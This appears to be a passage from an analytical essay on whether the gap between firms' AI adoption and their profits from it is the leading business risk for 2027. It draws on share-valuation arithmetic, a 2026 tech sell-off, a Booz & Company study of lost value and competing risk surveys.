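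A small change in expectations can move prices a long way. If profits grow at a steady rate *g* and investors require a return of *r*, a share is worth

price = next year's profit / (*r* − *g*)

At a required return of 9% and growth of 6%, the share is worth 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower their growth forecast to 5%, it is worth 25 times, a quarter less. So modest doubts about whether customers will profit could explain a fall as large as the chipmakers'. But raising the required return from 9% to 10% while growth stays at 6% has the same effect, and long-term interest rates rose in 2026. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Only the worry about returns is directly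 about the payoff, so the sell-off is weak evidence that customers are failing to profit.

AI shares can also fall because competition between AI companies drives down the price of tokens, which shrinks their profits but increases an insurer's savings. In that case the gap would narrow during a crash. A crash that cut off funding for new models and data centres could widen it instead. Such a crash would also hurt firms with no AI if their customers had lost savings or their banks had become cautious.

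The sharp correction that Marsh's investment paper warns of is probably a bigger danger to the economy as a whole in 2027 than poor returns at the firms using AI, because it can affect everyone within weeks. But persistent poor returns are one of the most likely triggers of a correction, so even firms that spend little on AI have good reason to pay attention to the gap.

### The case for putting the gap first

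If the magazine's headline is accurate, Marsh is the only organisation known to call the gap the defining risk for business in general. In the outlooks that Lisay covered, West Monroe and SAS make a version of this claim limited to insurers. Loran, a board adviser and former executive at Google, Maersk and Diageo, writes that "the constraint is us" and also treats the gap as a problem for leaders.

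A study of how companies lose value supports their case. *The Lesson of Lost Value*, published in strategy+business, describes how the consultancy Booz & Company examined 1,053 American public companies worth at least $1 billion in 2002. Over the next ten years, 103 of them trailed their industry by more than 10 percentage points a year. Booz read news and brokers' reports on each and judged that strategic blunders were the main cause in 81% of cases. Operational failures, fraud and outside shocks accounted for the rest.

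The 81% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Booz counted failed mergers and sharp changes in major costs as strategic blunders, on the grounds that managers should have foreseen them, so an oil shock could count as one. It also compared companies with their own industry, so a war that hurt every airline equally would hardly affect the results. Booz also sold advice on strategy, which gave it an interest in blaming strategic blunders. Even so, a firm that falls far behind similar firms has usually made a bad decision or missed a change in its market, and AI creates many chances to do both.

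The study also suggests why risk managers might overlook the gap. In about half the cases, the loss of value took months or years. Booz adds that risk teams have to assume the strategy is sound because they have no authority to question it. *An essay from Adrian Slywotzky* describes traditional risk managers as experts in fires, bad loans and computer failures. People with that training answer surveys like Allianz's, so they may leave out a danger that is the chief executive's responsibility.

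Marsh's commercial interest also explains less of its choice of the AI productivity gap than it might seem to, because Marsh arranges cyber insurance and could have made money from a warning about hackers too.

### The case against

Respondents to the Forum's and Allianz's surveys put other risks first, and AM Best's Carter stressed cyberattacks for 2027. None of them was replying to Marsh's warning, and both surveys predate the Iran war and the autumn sell-off. There is still a good argument for their choices, since war, hackers and a market crash can do great damage to a firm that has made no mistake.

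Most firms spend so little on AI that the productivity gap could put them in serious danger only if a rival used AI far better. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, few executives had seen AI affect their own firm's productivity, so few firms had such a rival at the start of 2026. Better models could change that quickly.

Marsh's warning is also hard to test as a prediction about a single year. By the end of 2027 it will be clear whether there was a major cyberattack or a crash, but firms will almost certainly still use AI more widely than they profit from it, whether the year went well or badly. A useful warning would specify which firms are likely to lose money and how much.

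Ranking the gap first is easier to defend for a firm that has borrowed heavily to rebuild its work around AI, or whose competitors have already cut their prices. Consulting Magazine's *One on One with Mercer's Adrian Slywotzky* (2007) quotes Slywotzky attributing such firms' exposure to bold commitments, which give a company its best chance of extreme success and also of collapse.
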